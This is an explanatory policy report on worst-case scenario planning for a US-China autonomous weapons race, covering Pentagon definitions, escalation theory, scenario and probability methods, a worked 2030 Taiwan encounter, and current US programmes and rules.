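# Worst-case scenario planning for an autonomous weapons arms race between the United States and China

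## What autonomous weapons, arms races and worst-case scenarios are

In worst-case scenario planning, analysts write out a severe but plausible course of events, step by step, and check which plans, forces and agreements would fail. Militaries have used this method since the early nuclear age. Defence analysts now apply it to autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a person ordering each attack. They are studying a contest over these weapons between the United States and China, and their main fear is a war that neither government chose.

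People use several of the basic terms loosely, and this causes practical problems. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or for "fully autonomous weapons". Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on these questions at the Pentagon, argue in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) that the dispute stemmed partly from a mismatch between the company's term and the Pentagon's.

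### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual definition comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive that the Pentagon first issued in 2012. Under it, a weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A person still switches the weapon on and sends it out but does not pick the target.

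Under the Pentagon's definition, an operator selects a target by choosing an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels. A general class, such as one model of tank, does not count as a specific group. If a commander chooses one flotilla and launches missiles that home in on it, the missiles are semi-autonomous, even if they steer themselves and control when they strike. Missiles set to attack any ship of a certain type within an area of sea are autonomous weapons, though the hardware might be identical.

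The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. AI is not part of the definition. A gun from the 1980s can therefore qualify, while a drone that uses modern AI may not if a person chooses all its targets. The Pentagon's directive excludes some weapons outright, including cyber weapons and mines, even though a sea mine also attacks without further orders.

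This wording may change. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

### How much the machine decides

Horowitz and Kahn treat autonomy as a matter of degree rather than something a weapon either has or lacks. The degree is how much discretion the weapon has in selecting and attacking targets, which depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it. Their examples go back to 1916, when the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. presented an "electric dog" that followed a light and promised that the same principle would guide torpedoes. In Vietnam, the United States dropped bombs that steered themselves onto bridges people had picked. By the 1980s it was fielding the Patriot air-defence missile and a close-in gun for ships, both of which can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any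 person. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds the Navy's Aegis combat system and Harpy-type loitering munitions to the list of old weapons that can select and attack targets under defined conditions.

The ship's gun and the Harpy can both pass the Pentagon's test. The gun sits on a crewed vessel, covers a short distance, and fires at objects that speed towards the ship as a missile would. A Harpy searches an area for enemy radars and dives into one. It has more discretion mostly because it covers more ground for longer and may meet more things that its designers did not foresee; cleverer software accounts for little of the difference. Planners therefore need to know what a country's autonomous weapons may attack, where, for how long, and who can stop them, not just that the country has them.

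Three phrases describe the human's role. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, a person supervises the weapon and can stop attacks that it starts. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody does either. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories and treats supervised weapons as separate from autonomous ones. The Pentagon's own glossary counts supervised weapons as autonomous, which seems the better choice for planning because a supervised weapon still selects its own targets if nobody stops it in time.

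American rules do not require a "human in the loop", though many people believe they do. Before the 2023 revision of Pentagon policy, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank), noted that the phrase appeared nowhere in the policy. The policy requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person can exercise that judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

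### Three decisions, and where the software sits

Horowitz and Kahn separate three stages of decision-making in the use of force. Leaders decide to start a military operation, commanders and their staffs decide what to target, and operators then use particular weapons against those targets. Militaries already make considerable use of AI at the second stage, through decision-support systems that recommend targets or actions to people but do not fire weapons themselves. US Central Command, for example, used a targeting and intelligence system called Maven during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Horowitz and Kahn insist that such systems are not weapons, because people decide whether to act on the recommendations.

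In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the software which combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs a fleet of drones should count as an autonomous weapon system once it can select and engage targets without an operator. They point out that the Pentagon's test concerns what a system does, not what it is made of, so it makes little sense to apply the test only to the drone if the software chooses the target. Tan, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), takes the milder view that the existing definitions need only an update.

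The two positions are closer than they look, because both depend on whether a person makes a real decision between the software's recommendation and the shot. As long as someone does, the software supports a decision. If that person drops out, or approves everything on the screen without looking, the software and the drones together meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, whatever the software is called. Planners have to watch for that change because it can happen without anyone buying a new weapon.

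Diplomats have met the same difficulty. After a decade of talks, a United Nations expert group agreed on 4 September 2026 to characterize lethal autonomous weapons as a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari objects that this combination keeps changing in a network. One sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it, and the nearest launcher may fire. Sari argues that it is not always possible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon, and that equipment that is harmless by itself may count as a component merely because it could contribute to an attack.

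Even careful writers use the strongest terms inconsistently. Bondar and Mande state that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, but later in the same piece they state that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements may be true under some reading of "fully", but the word is too ambiguous to use as the basis for an estimate of an enemy's forces.

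### Arms races

An arms race is a build-up in which each side arms because the other does. The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the classic account in 1958, in which two states or coalitions competitively increase their armaments in peacetime because their aims conflict or they fear each other. To show that two countries are racing, an analyst needs evidence that one side's choices changed the other's, since both may be buying more drones each year only because drones have become cheap and useful.

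Writers on military AI often describe an arms race without showing that each side is arming in response to the other. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2025), a Washington think tank, says the world's militaries, led by the United States and China, are racing to combine AI with autonomy. But the motive it gives, that the possible future advantages are too great to ignore, would be a reason to build these weapons even without a rival. American officials provide better evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, they have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. That would be an arms race, but so far the officials have described it only as a possibility.

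Huntington also distinguished races in numbers from races in quality, and thought that races in numbers were more likely to end in war. A race in autonomous weapons would probably involve both, with more drones and better software. The software would be hard to monitor, because a satellite can photograph a new missile silo but not an update that lets a remotely piloted boat choose its own targets.

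### How conflicts escalate

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict past a limit that at least one side considers important. Analysts classify it by what the people responsible intended.

Deliberate escalation, the simplest case, is when a government knowingly crosses the limit. Germany did this in February 1917, when it resumed unrestricted submarine warfare. Its leaders understood that the decision would probably bring the United States into the war, but gambled that Britain would collapse first.

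Inadvertent escalation happens when an actor takes a deliberate action without meaning to escalate, but another actor sees it as escalatory (Sacks, 2023, *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*). In the autumn of 1950, for example, American-led forces pushed north through Korea towards the Chinese border. Washington meant to finish a war with North Korea and discounted Beijing's warnings, but Beijing saw a threat to China and sent in its army.

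Accidental escalation begins with an unintended event, such as a malfunction or a mistaken strike. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States blamed faulty maps and databases for the choice of target. China did not accept the explanation, and the strike caused a crisis between the two countries, though it did not lead to fighting between them.

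Autonomous weapons make these categories harder to apply. Sacks imagines a defender that sets up a naval blockade of uncrewed vessels as a deterrent, programmed to attack any foreign craft that comes within a fixed distance. If the other side sails in without receiving or believing the warning, the escalation is inadvertent. If a vessel miscalculates the distance and fires on a ship that stayed outside the line, the escalation is accidental. In both cases, the other government sees a sunken ship and may well conclude that the attack was deliberate. If both sides have set their machines to respond, fighting could start or spread before people can intervene, which analysts call a flash war.

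### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date, and it is accurate if such events occur as often as the forecaster said they would. A scenario is an account of how one event could lead to another, which analysts write to test plans rather than to predict. It can be useful even if nothing like it ever happens, provided that each step could realistically follow from the one before and that working through the steps exposes a weakness planners can fix.

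Adding detail to a scenario makes it more useful but less probable. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, and few real scenarios have steps that likely. Yet detail also makes a story *feel* more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. The second group's average estimate was higher, 0.47% against 0.14%, even though both events together cannot be more likely than the break alone. A vivid account of a war over Taiwan will probably have the same effect on its readers.

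Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, did most to bring scenarios into defence planning. In the 1950s RAND's staff had to think about nuclear war with almost no experience to draw on, so they invented sequences of events and called them "scenarios", a word they took from the film business. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) Kahn asked what would happen if deterrence failed, and tabulated outcomes from two million to 160 million dead, with guesses at how long the economy would take to recover. The critic James Newman called the book "a moral tract on mass murder". Kahn replied in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) that refusing to examine such a war would not prevent it, and warned readers not to treat scenarios as predictions.

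Part of Newman's worry still holds, since a planner who rehearses a war many times may come to find it normal. But the method spread anyway. Planners at the oil company Shell took it up around 1970, and in 1993 the Pentagon based the size of its forces on fighting two imagined wars at nearly the same time, one with Iraq and one with North Korea. The Pentagon still tests its forces against classified planning scenarios. In 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on internal guidance that put a Chinese seizure of Taiwan at the centre of that planning.

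The worked case used from here on, an invented encounter between uncrewed American and Chinese forces in 2030, takes place near Taiwan for the same reason. All its numbers are illustrative. An analyst who builds such a case goes through these steps:

1. Choose the decision that the scenario should inform, and settle how severe it may be.
2. Set the baseline: what each side is building, and what rules it follows.
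3. Trace how rivalry could turn into an arms race.
4. Work out how much time people would have to decide.
5. Work out how people could lose control of the weapons.
6. Trace the path from a first incident to a major war.
7. Ask a red team, a group with the job of finding fault, to challenge the result.
8. Play the scenario as a wargame, in which players make the decisions and face the consequences.
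9. Use the findings in military plans, and list the signposts that would show the world moving towards the scenario.
10. Test safeguards and agreements against it.

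## Choosing the question and how severe the scenario should be

Analysts first identify who has to make a decision, because an outcome that ruins one decision may hardly matter to another. In 2020, for example, the US Air Force asked RAND how the world might change after a war with China or Russia. Priebe, Frederick and colleagues (2023) responded in *Alternative Futures Following a Great Power War* with four hypothetical wars, three of them against China. The Air Force did not want small clashes or an all-out nuclear exchange, so all four wars are largely conventional and last between three and eight months. The team varied who won because it expected the winner to have an outsized influence on the world afterwards. In one of the wars, the United States and Japan defeat China, and Russia and China then form a military alliance. An officer who has to win the war would call that the best of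 the four outcomes, but an officer planning the air force of the 2040s might disagree because of the new alliance.

Planning for autonomous weapons can require opposite worst-case scenarios for different purposes. Suppose American and Chinese uncrewed vessels meet off Taiwan. For a commander who must stop an invasion, the worst case is that the rules for firing are so strict that the American vessels hold their fire while the landing ships go past. For a diplomat who wants an agreement with Beijing, it is that the vessels fire exactly as their rules allow and start a war neither government wanted. Looser rules make the first outcome less likely and the second more likely.

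Analysts also have to choose the period and the countries the scenario covers. Two years is too short to change what a navy buys, while over twenty years almost any weapon might appear, and the scenario becomes speculation about technology. Choosing the countries is difficult too. Priebe and colleagues studied ten great-power wars since 1815 and found that leaders often misjudged who would join in. In 1950, for instance, Stalin and Kim Il Sung assumed that the United States would not fight for South Korea. Analysts still have to leave some countries out, since each one adds branches to the story, but they should record the omission as an assumption that could be wrong.

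### The most likely and the most dangerous enemy action

American joint doctrine, the common guidance for all the armed services, gives planners two standards of severity: the enemy's most likely move and the move most dangerous to the American force or its mission. To identify them, intelligence staff first list what the enemy could do, including moves that look unwise under the enemy's own doctrine but would seriously disrupt the American mission. For each move, they ask whether it could achieve the enemy's aim, whether the enemy has the time, space and resources for it, and whether the enemy would accept the risk. They also check that it differs from the other moves on the list and fits how the enemy has behaved before, while allowing for deliberate surprise. Then they rank the moves by likelihood and select the most likely and the most dangerous.

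Planners choose the most dangerous move from everything the enemy could do and might be willing to do, however unlikely. Near Taiwan, the most likely Chinese action in a given month might be more patrols, while the most dangerous might be a surprise attack on American bases. A commander who prepares only for patrols could lose the war on the first day. But preparing only for the surprise attack may mean keeping forces so ready to fire that they fire on a patrol.

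Staffs do less of this testing than the doctrine requires. Appleget, Kline and Burks explain that planners should play each of their own options against both enemy actions, so a plan with three options needs six wargames. They add that planners should repeat the work once the plan is more than a year old. Commands lack the time and staff to do anything close to that.

Planners who rely only on the most dangerous enemy course of action could miss the outcome they fear most, a flash war between autonomous weapons. An enemy course of action is something the enemy chooses to do, and nobody chooses a flash war. An intelligence officer might list "China sends out uncrewed vessels that may return fire", which looks fairly mild, and an American planner might write the same order for American vessels. The danger comes from the two orders in combination, which appears on neither list.

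### The reasonable worst case

The British government's standard covers accidents as well as attacks. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. For each risk, officials exclude highly unlikely extremes and describe a reasonable worst case, which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as "the worst plausible version of a risk".

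An older method paper for the classified assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, gives a number for "highly unlikely". In general, officials needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event would happen in the next year. For an attack, they could instead show credible evidence that someone had the intent and the capability to carry it out, and that Britain was vulnerable to it. This second route is sensible, because nobody can work out the yearly frequency of something that depends on an enemy's decision. (The paper also gives the threshold as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too small. People slip easily with numbers of this size.)

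The standard had its hardest test in 2020, with Covid-19. The UK's 2019 assessment had two worst cases for human infectious disease, an influenza pandemic that killed 820,000 people in Britain and a new disease, modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, that killed 200. Officials had no scenario for a new disease that spread as widely as influenza, although SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, had made one foreseeable. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* calls this a fundamental error.

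Planners for a war over Taiwan could easily leave a similar gap. They might prepare for a full invasion and for a collision between two drones, but never examine a collision that escalates into a conflict on the scale of an invasion.

The inquiry also criticized the influenza scenario for leaving out any countermeasures, which led officials to treat mass illness as inevitable and give little thought to preventing it. They also neglected domino effects, including harm from the government's own response. In a naval crisis, a government might respond to a first shot by putting more forces on alert or jamming the other side's communications, and either could widen the fighting. A scenario writer therefore has to state which safeguards the story assumes and what happens if people use them.

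Two earlier reviews had found related faults. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, reported concern that people read the reasonable worst case as a prediction. In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering advised officials to write several scenarios for each risk and not to let likelihood drive their priorities, since they could not estimate it with much confidence. Katharine Hammond, who ran the responsible secretariat before the pandemic, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that government could not plan for everything and that her staff did not realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. Her argument is a fair defence of having few scenarios but a weak one for leaving out a coronavirus pandemic. The inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range. The 2026 register still uses the reasonable worst case for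 each risk, though it now has eight linked scenarios among its 95 entries.

Even a good scenario may not lead anyone to act. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that the inquiry found all four UK governments knew in early 2020 that up to 80% of people might catch the virus in the reasonable worst case, yet still lost the month of February. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry's first report calls for fundamental reform to civil emergency planning*, Mark Sedwill, then the country's most senior civil servant, blamed excessive attention to how likely the worst case was. Officials had used probability to select scenarios, and then treated it as a reason to wait.

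The reasonable worst case is still the better standard for the worked case because it allows for accidents. The American questions about means and motive help keep the scenario plausible, and planners should also include milder versions of the same encounter.

### A test of plausibility

A threshold of 1 in 100,000 suits floods, which have long records. No such record exists for encounters between fleets of autonomous weapons, so analysts have to test the story one step at a time. A step stays in if it has satisfactory answers to all four of these questions:

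1. What causes it? The writer should be able to explain how the previous step leads to this one.
2. Does the capability exist, or has a government funded it?
3. Who acts, and why would they want to? If the step is a malfunction, the question becomes why someone gave the machine permission to fire.
4. Is there a precedent or an experiment? A war, an exercise, a wargame or a laboratory test can count, provided the writer explains how closely it resembles the step.

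One step in a scenario might have an American uncrewed vessel mistake a Chinese patrol boat for an attacker and fire. Jamming and darkness could cause the mistake. Weapons that can fire at incoming threats without an order have existed since the 1980s, and a commander who expects to lose contact with the vessel has a motive to let it defend itself. There is also a precedent from 2003, when American Patriot batteries in Iraq and Kuwait mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down. The step passes, although the precedent is imperfect because a boat moves far more slowly than a missile and leaves more time to check.

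In another scenario, Chinese command software launches an invasion of Taiwan on its own because it has calculated that the moment is right. No evidence shows that any system has this authority, and China's leaders have strong reasons to keep the decision for themselves. Because this step is not credible, analysts should put the scenario on a list of exclusions and note what evidence would justify restoring it.

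The test favours the familiar, which could be dangerous when the weapons are new. Priebe and colleagues point out that European officers had ample warning before 1914 of what modern firepower did to attacking troops. They had studied the Russo-Japanese War and other recent conflicts, but wrongly credited the results to things like morale and culture. American doctrine partly corrects for this bias by letting staff rule out an enemy move for lack of means only if they are highly confident that the enemy cannot improvise. It would also help to have someone who disagrees with the scenario's author judge the precedents.

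### Multiplying the steps

Like the ten-step chain described earlier, a story that passes the test at every step may still be unlikely as a whole. The worked case has six steps after a standoff begins:

1. Jamming cuts the links between some vessels and their operators.
2. One vessel misidentifies another and fires.
3. Vessels on the other side fire back.
4. A stray shot kills sailors on a crewed warship.
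5. The sailors' government attacks the bases that support the other side's vessels.
6. Leaders fail to agree on a halt within 72 hours.

If each step has a 50% chance of following from the ones before, the chance of all six is 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or 26%. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, and a moderate increase in each one makes the result almost 17 times larger.

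The multiplication is always valid if each figure is *conditional*, meaning the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Planners who ask one expert about jamming, another about target recognition and a third about Chinese politics can multiply the separate answers only if the steps are independent. In a crisis they rarely are, because the same cause may lie behind several of them.

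Suppose half of all standoffs are tense, with heavy jamming and nervous commanders, and the other half are calm. Each of the six steps has a 90% chance in a tense standoff and a 10% chance in a calm one, and the steps are independent within each kind of standoff. An expert who averages over both kinds will correctly put every step at 50%, and an analyst who multiplies the six averages will get 1.6%. But the true chance of all six steps is ½ × 0.9<sup>6</sup> + ½ × 0.1<sup>6</sup>, which is about 27%. The analyst missed that once the first step has happened, the standoff is probably a tense one, so the chance of the second step is 82% rather than 50%.

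The method paper from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry distinguishes linked risks from compound risks. Linked risks share a cause, or one causes the other, as when a storm brings both high winds and floods. Compound risks have no common cause but make each other worse, as when heavy snow arrives during a fuel shortage. When risks are linked, an analyst can't simply multiply the probabilities of the individual steps. A link can also make war less likely, since a first exchange of fire might frighten both governments into pulling their forces back. The analyst therefore has to argue at each step whether the link raises or lowers the chance of war.

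Even with so much uncertainty, the order of magnitude of the result is informative. The table assumes, purely for illustration, a 5% chance each year that a suitable standoff occurs.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all six steps after a standoff | Chance in any one year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | about 1 in 76 |
| 50% | 1.6% | about 1 in 1,280 |
| 20% | 0.0064% | about 1 in 312,500 |

Analysts who cannot choose between 50% and 60% may still be able to rule out the top or bottom row. The bottom row is below the old British threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the other two are far above it. The table covers only one route to a major war, and others exist, so the overall chance of such a war must be higher than the chance of this scenario.

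### How scenarios inflate probabilities

Working through a scenario can distort the probability estimates that analysts need. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from 284 experts over two decades, had expected that scenarios might make them more open-minded and so more accurate. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes his exercises from the early 1990s on the futures of Canada and Japan. Participants, some of them specialists on the country, judged how likely various futures were over the next five and ten years. In the Canadian exercise, these included Quebec's secession and the survival of the federation. Participants also worked through scenarios that divided these broad possibilities into more detailed versions and described how each might come about.

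Exactly one of the futures had to happen, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. After the scenarios, participants raised their estimates for several futures at once, which pushed the totals well above 100%. Quebec's voters narrowly rejected sovereignty in 1995, and the province is still part of Canada.

The experts whom Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, were more susceptible than the hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Although foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of the research, they seem to have found it easier to imagine how each story could come true, while hedgehogs dismissed stories that did not fit their theory. A planning team that recruits flexible, imaginative people may therefore be especially vulnerable.

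A simpler experiment by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) shows the same mechanism with no politics involved. They asked Stanford students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. When students judged specific causes separately, they gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. Listing the causes separately added 15 percentage points, even though both versions covered the same deaths.

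Defenders of scenarios reply that scenarios were never meant as forecasts. Priebe and colleagues call their wars "plausible, if unlikely" and want planners to use them to examine assumptions. Their historical research supports this use, since they found that leaders had made serious errors before all ten of the great-power wars they studied. (The sample probably exaggerates how badly leaders misjudge war, because a government that correctly foresees a ruinous war is less likely to start one.) If forecasts of war are this unreliable, a plan that works in several possible wars is safer than one that fits only the most likely war.

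That is a good argument for writing scenarios, but it does not remove Tetlock's problem. A commander cannot spend the same money on two dangers, so the choice between them depends on some belief about how likely each one is, even if nobody writes it down. If a vivid scenario has inflated that belief, it will distort the plan, and the rival may respond to the extra weapons with more of its own. A sensible precaution is to collect probability estimates before anyone reads the scenario, preferably from people who did not help write it. Anyone who later raises an estimate should have to say which other outcome has become less likely, so that the total stays at 100%.

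### The scope of the worked case

The worked case concerns the limits that the United States should place on its own autonomous weapons near Taiwan. Its scope, with illustrative numbers throughout, is as follows:

- The users are the staff of US Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters responsible for American forces in the region, and the civilian officials who approve its rules.
- By 2028 they must decide what American uncrewed vessels and aircraft may attack without a person's approval, where and for how long. They must also decide which safeguards to propose to China.
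- The build-up runs from late 2026 to 2030. The encounter begins on a night in October 2030, and the case follows it for 72 hours.
- The actors are the United States, China and Taiwan, with Japan included because American forces use bases there. Russia and North Korea stay out, which is an assumption to revisit.
- About 40 American and 60 Chinese uncrewed vessels operate east of Taiwan, with drones overhead. People on both sides supervise them and can stop an attack, but the vessels may return fire if they lose contact.
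- Both sides have only weapons that already exist or that a government has funded by the end of 2026. People keep control of all nuclear weapons.

At the start of the scenario, China's coast guard has begun inspecting merchant ships bound for Taiwan, and the United States has sent uncrewed vessels to watch. Neither government wants a war, so the scenario is suited to studying accidental and inadvertent escalation. Judging whether the United States could defeat an invasion requires a separate scenario.

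At its most severe, the scenario is a major conventional war, with attacks on ships and bases and thousands of deaths. It stops if either government prepares to use a nuclear weapon, because later decisions would no longer concern the rules for uncrewed vessels. Nuclear use is plausible. In one of the Taiwan wars that Priebe and colleagues describe, the fighting ends after China demonstrates a smaller, "nonstrategic" nuclear weapon.

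Two milder versions of the scenario fill the gap that the Covid inquiry found in Britain's planning. In one, uncrewed vessels sink each other for an hour, nobody dies, and both governments stop there. In the other, stricter American rules keep uncrewed American vessels from firing after they lose contact, and Chinese crews board several and tow them away.

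## What the United States and China are building and what rules they follow

The worked case allows only weapons that exist or that a government has funded by the end of 2026, so analysts have to use four labels to separate what the two countries have from what they have promised. A weapon is *fielded* if military units have it, *funded* if a government has committed money to it, *announced* if officials have only promised or displayed it, and *inferred* if analysts deduce it from doctrine, research or other weapons. Each label applies to a specific claim because a navy may have fielded a drone boat while the software that would let the boat choose a target is still in development.

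### American weapons and money

The best-known American programme, Replicator, fell well short of its goal. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. By August 2025 the military reportedly had hundreds. The Pentagon also used the word "autonomous" loosely. One of the first weapons it chose for Replicator was the Switchblade 600, a small flying munition whose operator normally picks the target. The work later passed to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

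Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since set a larger goal of tens of thousands of small attack drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. Human pilots fly many such drones by video link. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, American forces used LUCAS, a cheap long-range attack drone modelled on an Iranian one. LUCAS is fielded, but a drone that flies to coordinates a person has chosen is not an autonomous weapon. The air force's uncrewed fighters, which first flew in the second half of 2025, belong in the "funded" category.

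Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Pentagon wanted to triple its spending on autonomous warfare and had requested $74 billion for drones and counter-drone technology. More than $50 billion of that request was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received about $225 million the year before. Almost all of that increase depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority.

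The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a different way to pay. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the president's regular request, spread over areas that include drones, munitions and shipbuilding. The committee argues that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not bring lasting progress in any of them. The $74 billion is therefore best recorded as a request, and it includes defences against drones and many drones that people control.

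Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, led by a four-star officer and with some of the powers of a separate armed service. Under a schedule dated 30 November, the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

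At the time of the memo, the command still needed a new law and new money. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", which would presumably produce something weaker than Hegseth described. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money is supposed to come from a reconciliation bill that may not pass. The Senate's draft defense bill included a similar command, but a committee staffer told Breaking Defense that it would have only limited powers to buy equipment (*SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026).

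The worked case classes the command as "announced". Several programmes are meant to deliver many more uncrewed vessels and aircraft to the United States by 2030, so planners can assume that increase. They should not assume that one headquarters will have trained all the crews and written common rules by then.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Michael Horowitz, the official who led its 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023). But it requires the military to test an autonomous weapon realistically, review its legality, and leave room for human judgment. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator before continuing.

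Most U.S. autonomous weapons also have to pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and under secretaries of defense decide whether to approve them. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews.

Supervised weapons are exempt from senior review if they defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, or if they defend deployed uncrewed vessels against equipment such as missiles or boats. The American vessels off Taiwan in the worked case seem to fit the second exemption as long as somebody is watching them. But they may also return fire after losing contact, when nobody is supervising them. A lawyer could argue that a vessel designed to fight on without a link was never truly "operator-supervised" and should have gone through the full review. Another could answer that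 the vessels are normally supervised and jamming is an exception. Indo-Pacific Command's staff should settle the point before 2028. Otherwise, senior officials might never examine the vessels' ability to fire without supervision, which may be their riskiest feature.

People disagree about whether the directive restrains the military or helps it. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision had turned a vague review process into a clear procedure without adding major new limits. One of them, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers a green light. The directive can do both, because a developer who knows what evidence the reviewers want can build a safer weapon and get it approved sooner.

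The Pentagon itself has added to the confusion. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, but the directive does not require this. The Pentagon may only have meant that a person is always responsible, but a Chinese reader could reasonably take the statement as a promise about how American weapons operate.

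The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, made the directive less stable by ordering an update by 3 September and yearly reviews. Bondar and Mande of CSIS note that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, though it requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), worried that speed would take priority, asked Hegseth in a letter what would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgment.

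Four annual reviews could take place between the end of 2026 and the October 2030 encounter in the worked case. A planner can start from the 2023 text but should check that the scenario still works under a looser version.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over who decides what military AI may do. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models, and Anthropic would not drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its objection to the weapons was mainly that current models were not reliable enough, and it did not rule out such weapons forever. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier could not choose among lawful military missions. In late February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then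 declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The published wording barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's, though it sounds similar. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause adds little to the Pentagon's own rules. Any revision of Pentagon policy could weaken it further.

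The dispute reveals little about the software that will steer and aim a drone boat. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn argue that a weapon needs narrow, well-bounded software that runs on the weapon itself, and that it is not yet clear what a large language model would add. Language models matter more in command and planning software, where they can influence what people choose to attack.

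The June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have reason to want this, since a supplier that could switch off a weapon in wartime would be a serious weakness. But it also means that planners cannot rely on the manufacturer to stop a malfunctioning fleet. The military has to build a way to stop it into its own chain of command.

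### The Senate's draft rules

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence policy bill. The main rules, described in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), would require that people be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and end an attack. The weapons would also need fail-safes that allow manual control, and would have to keep records of what they targeted and why. The Pentagon would keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would ban using AI or autonomy to decide on a nuclear launch. At the same time, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

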